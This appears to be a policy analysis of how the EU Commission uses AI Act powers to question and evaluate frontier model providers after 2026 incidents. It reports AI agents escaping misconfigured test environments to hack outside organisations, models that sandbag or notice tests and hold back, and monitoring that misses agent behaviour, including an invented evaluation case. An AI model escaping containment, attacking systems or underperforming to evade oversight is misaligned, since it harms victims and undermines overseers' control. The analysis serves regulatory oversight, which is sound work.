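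At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were meant to attack a simulated network, but Irregular, the company's testing partner, had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. KultureGeek says the models used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The Anthropic case is therefore weaker evidence than the OpenAI case of what frontier models can do, but more useful for judging how a company supervises its contractors. Article 91 is awkward to use in the Anthropic case because Irregular isn't the provider of the model, so the Commission has to investigate its mistakes through Anthropic.

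Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports an official's statement on 31 July that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The official added that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission could not send a formal request that day because its powers began on 2 August. It could still ask about events in July after that date, because the providers' duties had already applied for a year.

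On 9 October, Virkkunen told a meeting of the scientific panel about similar losses of control outside these two companies, at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports the meeting, says agents had attacked European websites as well as American and Australian ones. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, also says AI systems attacked European IT systems. Neither account names a European victim, and in November the Commission was still asking the companies which incidents had affected the EU.

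Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. If the Commission opens a case, the companies will probably contest this interpretation first.

### The further questions of 6 November

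Press reports in October gave the impression that the Commission had already begun an inquiry into the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Punto Informatico both called this an investigation.

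In Dublin, Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, which are the subjects of the August letters. In Lisbon in November, she told reporters that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the Office had sent specific questions about the incidents, and she presented these as a new step. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people who say that the Commission contacted both companies in October about the breaches. That may refer to less formal contact, or the October reports may have wrongly linked the August letters to the incidents.

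In November, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened, and with which models;
- which of them had affected Europe;
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what the company knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The last question may be the most important, because much of the case for letting a company run powerful agents internally depends on its ability to see what they are doing. If monitoring them is getting harder, a safety argument that the company wrote months earlier may no longer hold.

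Virkkunen said the Commission asked the new questions because it lacked an overall picture, despite having received incident reports. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Her account is consistent with the official's statement in July that both companies had briefed the Commission early, because he was referring to the two best-known cases and she was describing the whole series, including incidents at other companies.

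Her remark is still damaging, because the duty to report serious incidents means the Commission should not have to learn of one from a newspaper. The company may not have detected the incident, or it may have judged in good faith that it fell below the reporting threshold. It may also have known and kept quiet. The Commission can't tell which of these happened without more information.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, 18 days after the Commission sent its questions. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

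On the public record, there was no formal investigation yet. Under the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can use its investigative powers, including requests for information, before it opens proceedings, and it doesn't have to open any after reading the replies.

### Other ways information reaches the AI Office

Requests for information are limited by what officials know to ask, so officials need other sources to work out where to look.

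Providers' own incident reports are the most direct source, but they leave out whatever the provider missed or judged too minor to report. By the time enforcement started, the Commission had also set up channels for other people to report problems. Fortune (2026) mentions a whistleblower tool, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) describes confidential channels for employees and users who suspect a violation. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, the whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model.

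Employees are the most valuable of these sources for evaluating frontier models. An engineer may know that a test ran for two hours when it should have run for two weeks, or that a manager removed an awkward result. The Commission could then ask the company for the relevant log, and the company would have to produce it or risk a fine. Confidentiality matters a great deal, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn suggests. The tool can hide an employee's name, but the company may still work out who it was if only four people knew about the test.

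Downstream providers see less of how a model is developed but more of what it does in use. Suppose the Dutch company in the earlier example finds that its recruitment tool has started sending applicants' files to an outside server, and traces this to the American company's model. It could complain under Article 89(2) that the American company gave it inadequate documentation or failed to reduce systemic risk.

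According to the Mondaq article, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to send a request under Article 91, but it doesn't decide whether the American company is at fault or impose a penalty. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them without a decision against the American company, the Procedural Regulation gives the Dutch company a chance to comment first. The Dutch company might hesitate to complain, since it depends on the American company for its product.

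### What a count of incidents can and can't show

The Commission's question about how many incidents happened is hard to answer partly because a company must first decide what counts as an incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or more than 700, depending on whether the company counts attacks or agents. Anthropic's three break-ins could be counted as one misconfiguration or three breaches. Two companies with identical records could therefore truthfully report very different numbers, so the Commission needs to define an incident before it compares them.

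The harder problem is that a company can only report the incidents it found. Suppose it reports six. If *d* is the share of incidents that its monitoring detects, the best estimate of the true number is:

N = 6 / d

The true number of incidents is about seven if the monitoring catches 90% of them, and about 30 if it catches 20%. The company's list looks the same in both cases, so the Commission could not tell which number is closer to the truth even if the company replied honestly.

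Documents can help estimate *d* if the Commission has a second list of incidents from another source. Suppose journalists, victims and whistleblowers have identified five incidents at the company, and four of them are also among the company's six. The company then found 80% of the incidents that others know about, which suggests a true total of seven or eight. The Commission already has the start of such a list, because it learned of some cases from the press. But this method probably underestimates the total, because a spectacular attack is likely to end up on both lists, while an agent that quietly copies a few files may appear on neither.

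Evaluators could measure *d* more directly by telling agents to make 50 attempts to leave a sealed copy of the company's test environment and counting how many set off an alarm in the company's monitoring. If 20 do, *d* is 40% and the six reported incidents suggest a true total of about 15. This assumes that the staged escapes are about as easy to spot as real ones. A model that hides its actions would be harder to catch than one that follows an evaluator's script, so the real total could be higher.

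Documents would not reveal some problems, such as the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Before METR found it, Anthropic could have handed over every document it had about its monitoring, and none would have mentioned the flaw.

Documents are better than model tests for most questions about the past. The Commission needs emails, approvals and contracts to find out who allowed a test environment to connect to the internet, whether anyone noticed a warning, and when the company decided to tell the authorities. A test in December can't show what people knew in July, or even that the problem has gone away. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 300 runs, it could still do so in almost 1% of runs, which would be a serious problem for a company that runs thousands of agents a day.

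To assess reports that frontier models are getting harder to monitor, the Commission can start with the companies' own measurements, but these come from the monitoring systems whose reliability is in doubt. If the replies of 24 November don't settle the matter, the Commission also has the power to test a model itself, which its *Article 92* page summarises. Insufficient information from a provider is one of the grounds for using that power.

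## The power to evaluate a model and the access it can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can test a GPAI model itself or appoint experts to test it, and it can order the provider to give them access. Most of the practical detail is in the Procedural Regulation. That Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power began to apply.

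### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 92 contains two grounds for an evaluation:

- The Commission needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The Commission wants to investigate EU-level systemic risks from a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

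The Commission can run a compliance evaluation on any GPAI model, but it has to request documents first. It can start a risk evaluation without requesting documents or waiting for an alert, but only for a model with systemic risk. Nobody has designated the distilled 70-billion-parameter model as having systemic risk, so the Commission would need either an unsatisfactory answer to a document request or a designation before it could demand access.

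The Act doesn't define "insufficient". A complete and honest answer can still be insufficient if it leaves open whether the provider complies. For example, complete records of a two-hour hacking test don't show what the model would do if given two weeks.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board can't block the evaluation. Before it requests access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This is often sensible, because officials who don't know which versions of a model exist may ask for the wrong one.

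The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Under the Commission's Procedural Regulation, as adopted, a decision requesting access must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

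The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. But Article 92 doesn't let officials enter a data centre and take access themselves, so they need the provider's engineers to create the accounts and set up the machines.

### How the scientific panel raises an alert

Under the European Union's rules for the panel, issuing a qualified alert under Article 90 requires at least a simple majority, which would be 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the alert must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends the alert and the evidence through a secure interface.

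A third of the panel's members, or 20, can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider. This lets members who are worried but unsure look for evidence that might persuade 11 more colleagues to support an alert. The panel has no right of its own to test a model, so without such documents its alerts would have to rely largely on published research, incidents and the members' own experiments with public products.

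The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. According to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the Office must either launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert, though it can first ask the panel for more information. The Office therefore has to respond to an alert, but it could decide to send another letter or do nothing.

Neither the panel nor the Commission had announced a qualified alert by early December 2026. An unannounced alert is possible, but there is no sign of one.

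### What each form of access can show

Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation lists several forms of access that the Commission may request. Each is useful for answering different questions, and a stronger form isn't always better.

Testers can use an API to send the model prompts and see how it behaves for an ordinary user. But if the model fails to break into a simulated network, they often can't tell whether it lacked the skill, refused, was blocked by a filter or held back on purpose.

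The Procedural Regulation doesn't define **internal access**. It most naturally means access to the tools and model versions that the company's own staff use, such as the helpful-only version. With that version, testers could repeat the attack without the refusals and see whether the model succeeds. They might also get the model's full written reasoning, which companies often withhold from customers, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints could show whether a worrying behaviour appeared at some stage and later disappeared from view.

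**Source code** includes the programs that train the model, run it, filter its answers and monitor its agents. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argues that access to source code adds no value. That is mostly right for tests of what the model can do, but evaluators can also use the code to check whether a safeguard works in every case the company says it does. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have had little chance of finding the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

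Access to the **weights** lets testers train the model further and measure how much work an attacker would need to remove its refusals or add a missing skill. Testers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These might indicate that the model has detected a test even when its output doesn't mention one, although researchers can't yet interpret them reliably.

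In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argues for access to weights and infrastructure, partly by citing METR's test of OpenAI's o3. METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. But OpenAI could have shared the written reasoning without sharing the weights, so the example is a better argument against relying on an API than for access to weights.

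**Hosting infrastructure** means the computers and networks on which the model runs. With access to it, testers could check whether a supposedly sealed test environment has a route to the internet, which was the problem in the summer's incidents. They could also check whether customers get the same model and filters as the testers. Testers can't check either of these from the weights alone, because the weights are the same file wherever the model runs.

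Finally, the Commission can ask to inspect and modify the **system state** while testers interact with the model. The Procedural Regulation doesn't define this term either. For an agent, it plausibly means everything the agent is working with at a given moment, including its instructions, notes, open files and internal calculations. Suppose an agent abandons an attack after noting that the network looks artificial. Inspecting the state might suggest that it stopped for that reason. To test this, the testers could return the agent to the moment before it noticed, remove whatever made the network look artificial, and let it continue.

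The access can also include every level that the provider gives its own employees, but under the final text it is "not limited to" this. If access were limited to employee level, a company could keep the Commission from inspecting the weights by arranging its systems so that no employee could inspect them.

The list doesn't include conversations with staff, which OpenAI has offered its embedded evaluators, according to thezvi. The Commission can ask the company questions under Article 91, but neither article expressly gives it the right to interview an engineer about a GPAI model.

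This gap matters because some of the most important facts about a safety test are the provider's own choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points to choices about what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them.

Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier companies. Article 92 would be an awkward basis for a permanent team, because each request for access needs a stated purpose and a particular model to evaluate.

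### Speed, restrictions and logging

A provider could grant access but make the evaluation useless by slowing the model down. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time).

Suppose the testers want to make 300 attempts at a long hacking task, and each attempt takes 5 million tokens of output:

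300 × 5 million = 1.5 billion tokens

At 100 tokens a second, the tests would take almost six months of continuous running. To finish within 20 business days, or four weeks, the testers would need about 620 tokens a second, day and night. A rate limit that ordinary customers would never notice could therefore keep the Commission from finishing the tests in time.

The provider must also ensure that access comes without technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". For example, a filter that blocks every request for attack code would impede testers who want to measure the model's underlying skill, but it should stay on if the Commission wants to know how well it works. "Other" constraints probably include contract terms that forbid hacking tests and rules that automatically suspend suspicious accounts.

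Under the most contentious condition, the Commission may require the provider to switch off logs that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. It could also train its next model on the same tasks, which would make the tests useless for later evaluations.

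CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, objects that logs are essential for security and that switching them off conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. BSA adds that the provider could no longer check whether the Commission had used the access only for the stated purpose.

The industry's concern is reasonable, because if a thief stole an official's password, the provider might not notice someone copying files through the Commission's account. But the content of the tests can be hidden without switching off every log. The provider could still record who logs in and how much data leaves its systems, while only the Commission keeps the prompts and answers. The words "to the extent necessary" seem to favour this compromise. BSA suggests a jointly agreed logging protocol, which could achieve the same result if the provider can't use the negotiations to delay the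 tests.

### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. There are several ways to choose them:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest and select experts by the criteria in the call.
- It can use such a call to create a standing list, then choose from the list without another selection procedure.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
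- It can buy the work under the EU's procurement rules.

The standing list should save time in an urgent case. Procurement is better suited to work that needs a whole team and its equipment. The AI Office has chosen a consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory, for a contract of this general kind, to develop tools for evaluating cyber offence and carry out technical assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Article 92 doesn't require a provider to wait for a test before launching a model, though ITPro suggests that the consortium's work could lead to mandatory audits before release.

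When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude the expert. The expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

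Uuk compares this with stricter European rules. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. Until August 2028, however, Uuk would let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation, because so few others have the necessary skills. After that, he would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. He also proposed barring experts from joining a GPAI provider for 12 months after an evaluation. The final text doesn't include this ban, so an expert could test a company's model and take a job there soon afterward.

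Experts have to protect confidential information, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. The EU's general rule on professional secrecy also binds them, even after their work ends.

The provider cannot veto an expert's appointment. If it believes that an expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, it can submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet them. That is a high standard, and nothing in the Procedural Regulation suspends the evaluation in the meantime. The clause on ending an appointment cites the wrong paragraph for the provider's observations. This is almost certainly a numbering mistake, and a court would probably treat it as one.

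Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel as evaluators, although CCIA Europe objects that the Act doesn't give the panel this task. The association is also concerned about impartiality, and this objection is stronger because a member who voted for an alert would have some stake in showing it was justified. The Commission can avoid most of this problem by choosing members who didn't work on the alert or, better, experts from outside the panel.

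### An invented case, from alert to results

The following case is invented. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model has reported that the model never reached tier 3, which means finding and using unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Two university teams then each publish a paper with experiments that suggest the model can reach that tier. A panel member drafts a qualified alert, 34 of the 60 members vote for it, and the panel sends it to the AI Office with both papers.

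Within two weeks, the Office decides to act and requests the transcripts of the provider's tests. The transcripts show that every attempt stopped after two hours. In a structured dialogue, the provider explains that longer tests would have cost too much. The Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts a decision requesting access.

The stated purpose is to find out whether the model can reach tier 3 when it has as much time as a patient attacker. The decision requires the provider to supply, within 15 working days:

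- the helpful-only version and the version that customers use, both running on a sealed network in the provider's data centre;
- a speed of at least 800 tokens a second;
- an account that automatic abuse checks won't suspend;
- the ability to pause an agent, change its state and restart it.

The provider must stop recording the testers' prompts, but it can keep its login records. The Commission doesn't request a copy of the weights, because none of the planned tests needs one.

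The Commission appoints three security specialists from its standing list. The provider objects that one of them worked for a competitor. That contract ended 15 months ago and had nothing to do with AI models, so the Commission does not replace the specialist.

The experts first repeat the provider's test on the helpful-only version, and none of 40 two-hour attempts succeeds. They then allow five days for each of another 40 attempts, and six succeed. If the extra time made no difference, the chance of all six successes falling in the longer group would be about 1.3%, so the time limit is a likely explanation for the provider's result. On the customer version, with its safeguards, one of 40 five-day attempts succeeds.

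In ten of the failed long attempts, the agent had noted that the network looked artificial. The experts restart these ten from just before that point, with the clue removed, and three succeed. The model could have been holding back, or a second attempt could sometimes work by luck, so the experts also have to restart the same ten with the clue left in place and compare the results.

Every number in the provider's report was correct, but the model could do more than the report indicated. The Commission could now use the findings to seek changes from the provider. If all 40 long attempts had failed, its case would have been weaker, because the true success rate could still have been as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level.

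### From the March draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft of the Procedural Regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* give the draft's wording on access and experts. The final text differs in several ways from the draft as described in these accounts and the consultation responses.

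| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of access | From APIs to weights, infrastructure and employee-level access | The same list, and employee-level access is expressly not the limit |
| Purpose | No test linking the scope of access to the purpose of the evaluation | Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation |
| Speed and restrictions | Apparently no specific rule | The Commission may set minimum speeds, and the provider must remove constraints that materially impede testing |
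| Logging | The provider may have to "disable and remove" it | The provider may have to disable it |
| Live data through an API | The Commission decides how and for how long | The same, but the Commission may first invite the provider to suggest other methods |
| Concerns about an expert | No formal way for the provider to object | The provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No required declaration | A required declaration |

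The industry gained the link to the purpose of the evaluation and a say about experts. The minimum time for answering preliminary findings also rose from 14 to 21 days. But the Commission rejected the industry's main requests. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to prefer API access and to use anything more intrusive only as a last resort. BSA wanted it to remove weights, source code and employee-level access from the list, and to require a structured dialogue before any request.

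PPC Land also quotes AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, which called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". It complained that providers had no way to contest the terms before complying, and the final text doesn't add one. A provider could challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, but that wouldn't automatically suspend the decision.

Some professional feedback was hostile, but the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed the draft as a well-structured framework.

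Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, supported the broad access powers and asked for more. The final text includes the declarations of interest he wanted and allows the Commission to dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. But it does not require a summary of the results to be published, or longer evaluations for more complex or riskier models. Outsiders may therefore never learn what the Commission tested or how thoroughly.

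He also wanted an explicit right to test models before and after the provider adds safeguards. The final text doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but the Commission can probably demand them. Such a "helpful-only" version normally comes from the same pre-training run, so it counts as the same model under the guidelines. The provider must also give access to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation.

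### Whether the Regulation goes too far

Article 92(3) allows the Commission to request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access or logging. CCIA Europe therefore argues that the draft's access list strongly contrasts with the Act. BSA's public statement likewise urged the Commission to remain "within the scope agreed by co-legislators". These objections rest on the sound legal principle that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself powers that Parliament and the Council didn't grant.

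Article 92(3) is broadly worded, though. "Including" introduces an example, and "further appropriate technical means" would mean very little if APIs and source code were the only options. BSA itself describes the provision as "deliberately open-ended". BSA's stronger argument is that the purpose of an evaluation limits the access the Commission can demand. The Commission seems to have accepted this when it required access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

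The Commission's power to demand access has to be assessed separately for each form of access. Access to the weights is the easiest to justify, because Article 92(3) concerns access to the model and the weights are the model's essential part. It would be odd if the Commission could read the surrounding software but not examine the trained network.

The permission to modify the system state is also defensible if the testers use a separate copy. BSA objects that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models, not intervene in them, and warns that officials might alter a live model. Changing the service that customers were using would be a serious problem, but changing the state of an isolated test agent is an ordinary experimental method. The final wording refers to the state "during interaction with the model".

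Access to hosting infrastructure is harder to demand. BSA points out that many providers rent computers from cloud companies and may have no right to let officials in. Thousands of others may be running an open-weight model on their own machines. Article 92 puts the duty on the model's provider, so it gives the Commission no clear way to demand access from the cloud company. The final text doesn't resolve this. The sensible interpretation is that a provider must give access to whatever it controls. Testers can often run an open-weight model on the Commission's own computers anyway.

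The logging rule has the weakest basis in Article 92(3), because switching off a log isn't a form of access. The Commission can rely instead on Article 92(6), which requires it to set "the detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluations. Confidential testing is plausibly such a condition. An order to switch off all of a provider's security logs would be much more vulnerable in court than one that covered only logs of the tests' content.

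The Commission must find the available information insufficient before it evaluates a model for compliance, but the Act sets no such condition for an evaluation of systemic risk. CCIA Europe's claim that access must be a last resort is therefore only partly right. As CCIA Europe also notes, Article 78 limits the Commission to strictly necessary data, and this applies to both kinds of evaluation.

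The Regulation therefore probably stays within the Act, but an individual decision could exceed it. A decision would be easy to challenge if the Commission demanded every form of access without explaining why. It would be much harder to overturn if the Commission asked for the weights to test a specific suspicion of sandbagging, especially if it had already tried testing the model through an API.

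### The danger of moving the weights

The Commission shouldn't necessarily take a copy of the weights, even if it may legally examine them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes, so a copy would fit on a portable drive, and nobody could get it back if it were stolen.

BSA cites a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, that catalogued 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. BSA argues that an order to hand over weights would conflict with the strict controls that regulators expect from providers, and warns that governments with weaker legal safeguards would make similar demands.

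Asked by journalists in May 2026 how the Commission would secure its access to models, its spokesman gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The final text requires experts to maintain security protocols but doesn't set a technical standard for storing weights. A reasonable minimum would be the level of security that the Code of Practice requires from providers, because attackers could otherwise target the Commission or a small team of experts more easily.

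The Procedural Regulation, however, refers to *access* to weights, which testers can have without moving the file. They could work in the provider's data centre, fine-tune a copy there and leave with only their results. Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument for embedded assessments, which they say can offer deeper access under stronger security controls. BSA itself accepts secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the model.

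The drawback is that the provider controls the building and the machines, so it could watch the tests or supply a different model from the one it sells. To help detect a substitution, officials could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights with that of the model serving customers. They would still need access to the hosting infrastructure to check that the provider hadn't faked the comparison.

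On-site access seems better for almost every test in this section. Taking a copy of the weights might be justified if the Commission had good evidence that the provider was interfering with the tests, and if it could store the weights at least as securely as the provider does. The argument about precedent also favours testing on site, since a foreign government that followed the EU's example would then make supervised visits rather than take copies of the weights.

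### Whether the Commission has evaluated a model

The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. In October, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission was still only requesting information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* described an evaluation as a possible next step. On 2 December, Mätzler wrote that the AI Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The appointment suggests preparation but isn't evidence that a test had begun.

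If the replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent on 24 November do not allow the Commission to judge whether the companies complied, it can order a compliance evaluation. It can also investigate the systemic risks of the companies' most advanced released models without first finding the replies insufficient.

Choosing which model to test may be harder. OpenAI could argue that Article 92 doesn't cover the internal research model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's power to test a model already on the EU market would be harder to dispute, but if that model came from a different pre-training run, its behaviour might reveal little about the one that escaped.

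## Access by consent and access by right

No Commission evaluation under Article 92 has become public. By September 2026, ENISA was testing some of the most advanced models, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to it, and reaching agreement with Anthropic took months. In the spring, critics concluded that the EU could inspect frontier models only with the companies' permission, which was true then and is still true for some models.

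### The talks over Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The technology news site Techzine reports that the company restricted access to a group of more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which could use the model only for defence under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had evaluated Mythos before its release. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by early June the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have obtained access.

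On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model. The Decoder reports that he avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access. According to Quartz, the meetings had not yet covered access.

OpenAI had just offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for cybersecurity work. Regnier said access would help the Commission monitor the model's deployment and address "certain security concerns", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another part of DG CONNECT would get access.

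The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* pointed out that the Commission had not used its power to designate models as having systemic risk. But designating Mythos would not have given the Commission access to it, because designation only adds duties for the provider and Article 92 did not apply until August.

The Commission came under political pressure too. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six groups wrote to Virkkunen to ask that ENISA get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports both episodes.

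Commission officials flew to San Francisco in the last week of May, and on 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. An ENISA spokesperson said that Anthropic had offered access but that the two sides were still working out the conditions. One open point was how much Anthropic would see of EU systems while ENISA used the model. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC, reported that the offer also needed approval from the US government, which had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments.

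### The American order and the G7

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is for general use. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's foreign employees and that the company therefore had to disable both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

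Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak for Fable 5. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries lost access to Mythos 5, including some that ran critical infrastructure in France, Germany and Italy, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The Commission responded that the US export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

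The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June and discussed a scheme to give advanced American models to "trusted partners", who could have been countries or companies. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the French president argued nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. The summit ended without an agreement.

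The US government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

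### What EU bodies received, and on what terms

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency had already received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

| Model | Access for EU bodies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI offered it in May, and StartupCafe says the EU obtained it that month |
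| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ENISA received it before September's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA had it about a week after OpenAI released it on 3 September |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No confirmed access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | ENISA has it, for defensive use only |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access as of September |

The American order explains only part of the delay with Mythos, because ENISA waited another ten weeks after the order ended. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says that only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 immediately after 30 June, although the Commerce Department no longer required a licence. It is unclear whether this restriction was Anthropic's choice or part of an understanding with Washington. The article also cites Bloomberg's account of months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access.

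The Commission has confirmed access only for ENISA, not for the AI Office, and it has not named any national authority that received these models. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards are on.

ENISA is a member of Anthropic's own programme, an arrangement the company can presumably end. Article 55 sets out the provider's duties. The Next Web is therefore wrong to present the arrangement as one of the first examples of the AI Act working as intended, and to say that Article 55 gives regulators the ability to examine models.

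### Using a model for defence and evaluating its risks

European governments wanted access to Mythos for two different reasons, though much of the debate treats access as a single thing. A hospital's software supplier wants to use the model to find and repair flaws in its code before a criminal finds them. An evaluator wants to know how much the model would help such a criminal and whether its safeguards would prevent this.

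Thousands of organisations may need to use the model for years to defend their systems. They also have to give it their vulnerable code, so ENISA and Anthropic had to agree on what Anthropic could see. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. That is reasonable for catching attackers, but a government agency might not want a foreign company to hold a list of the agency's unfixed security flaws for a month.

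An evaluation needs fewer people and less time, but often deeper access, such as the helpful-only version.

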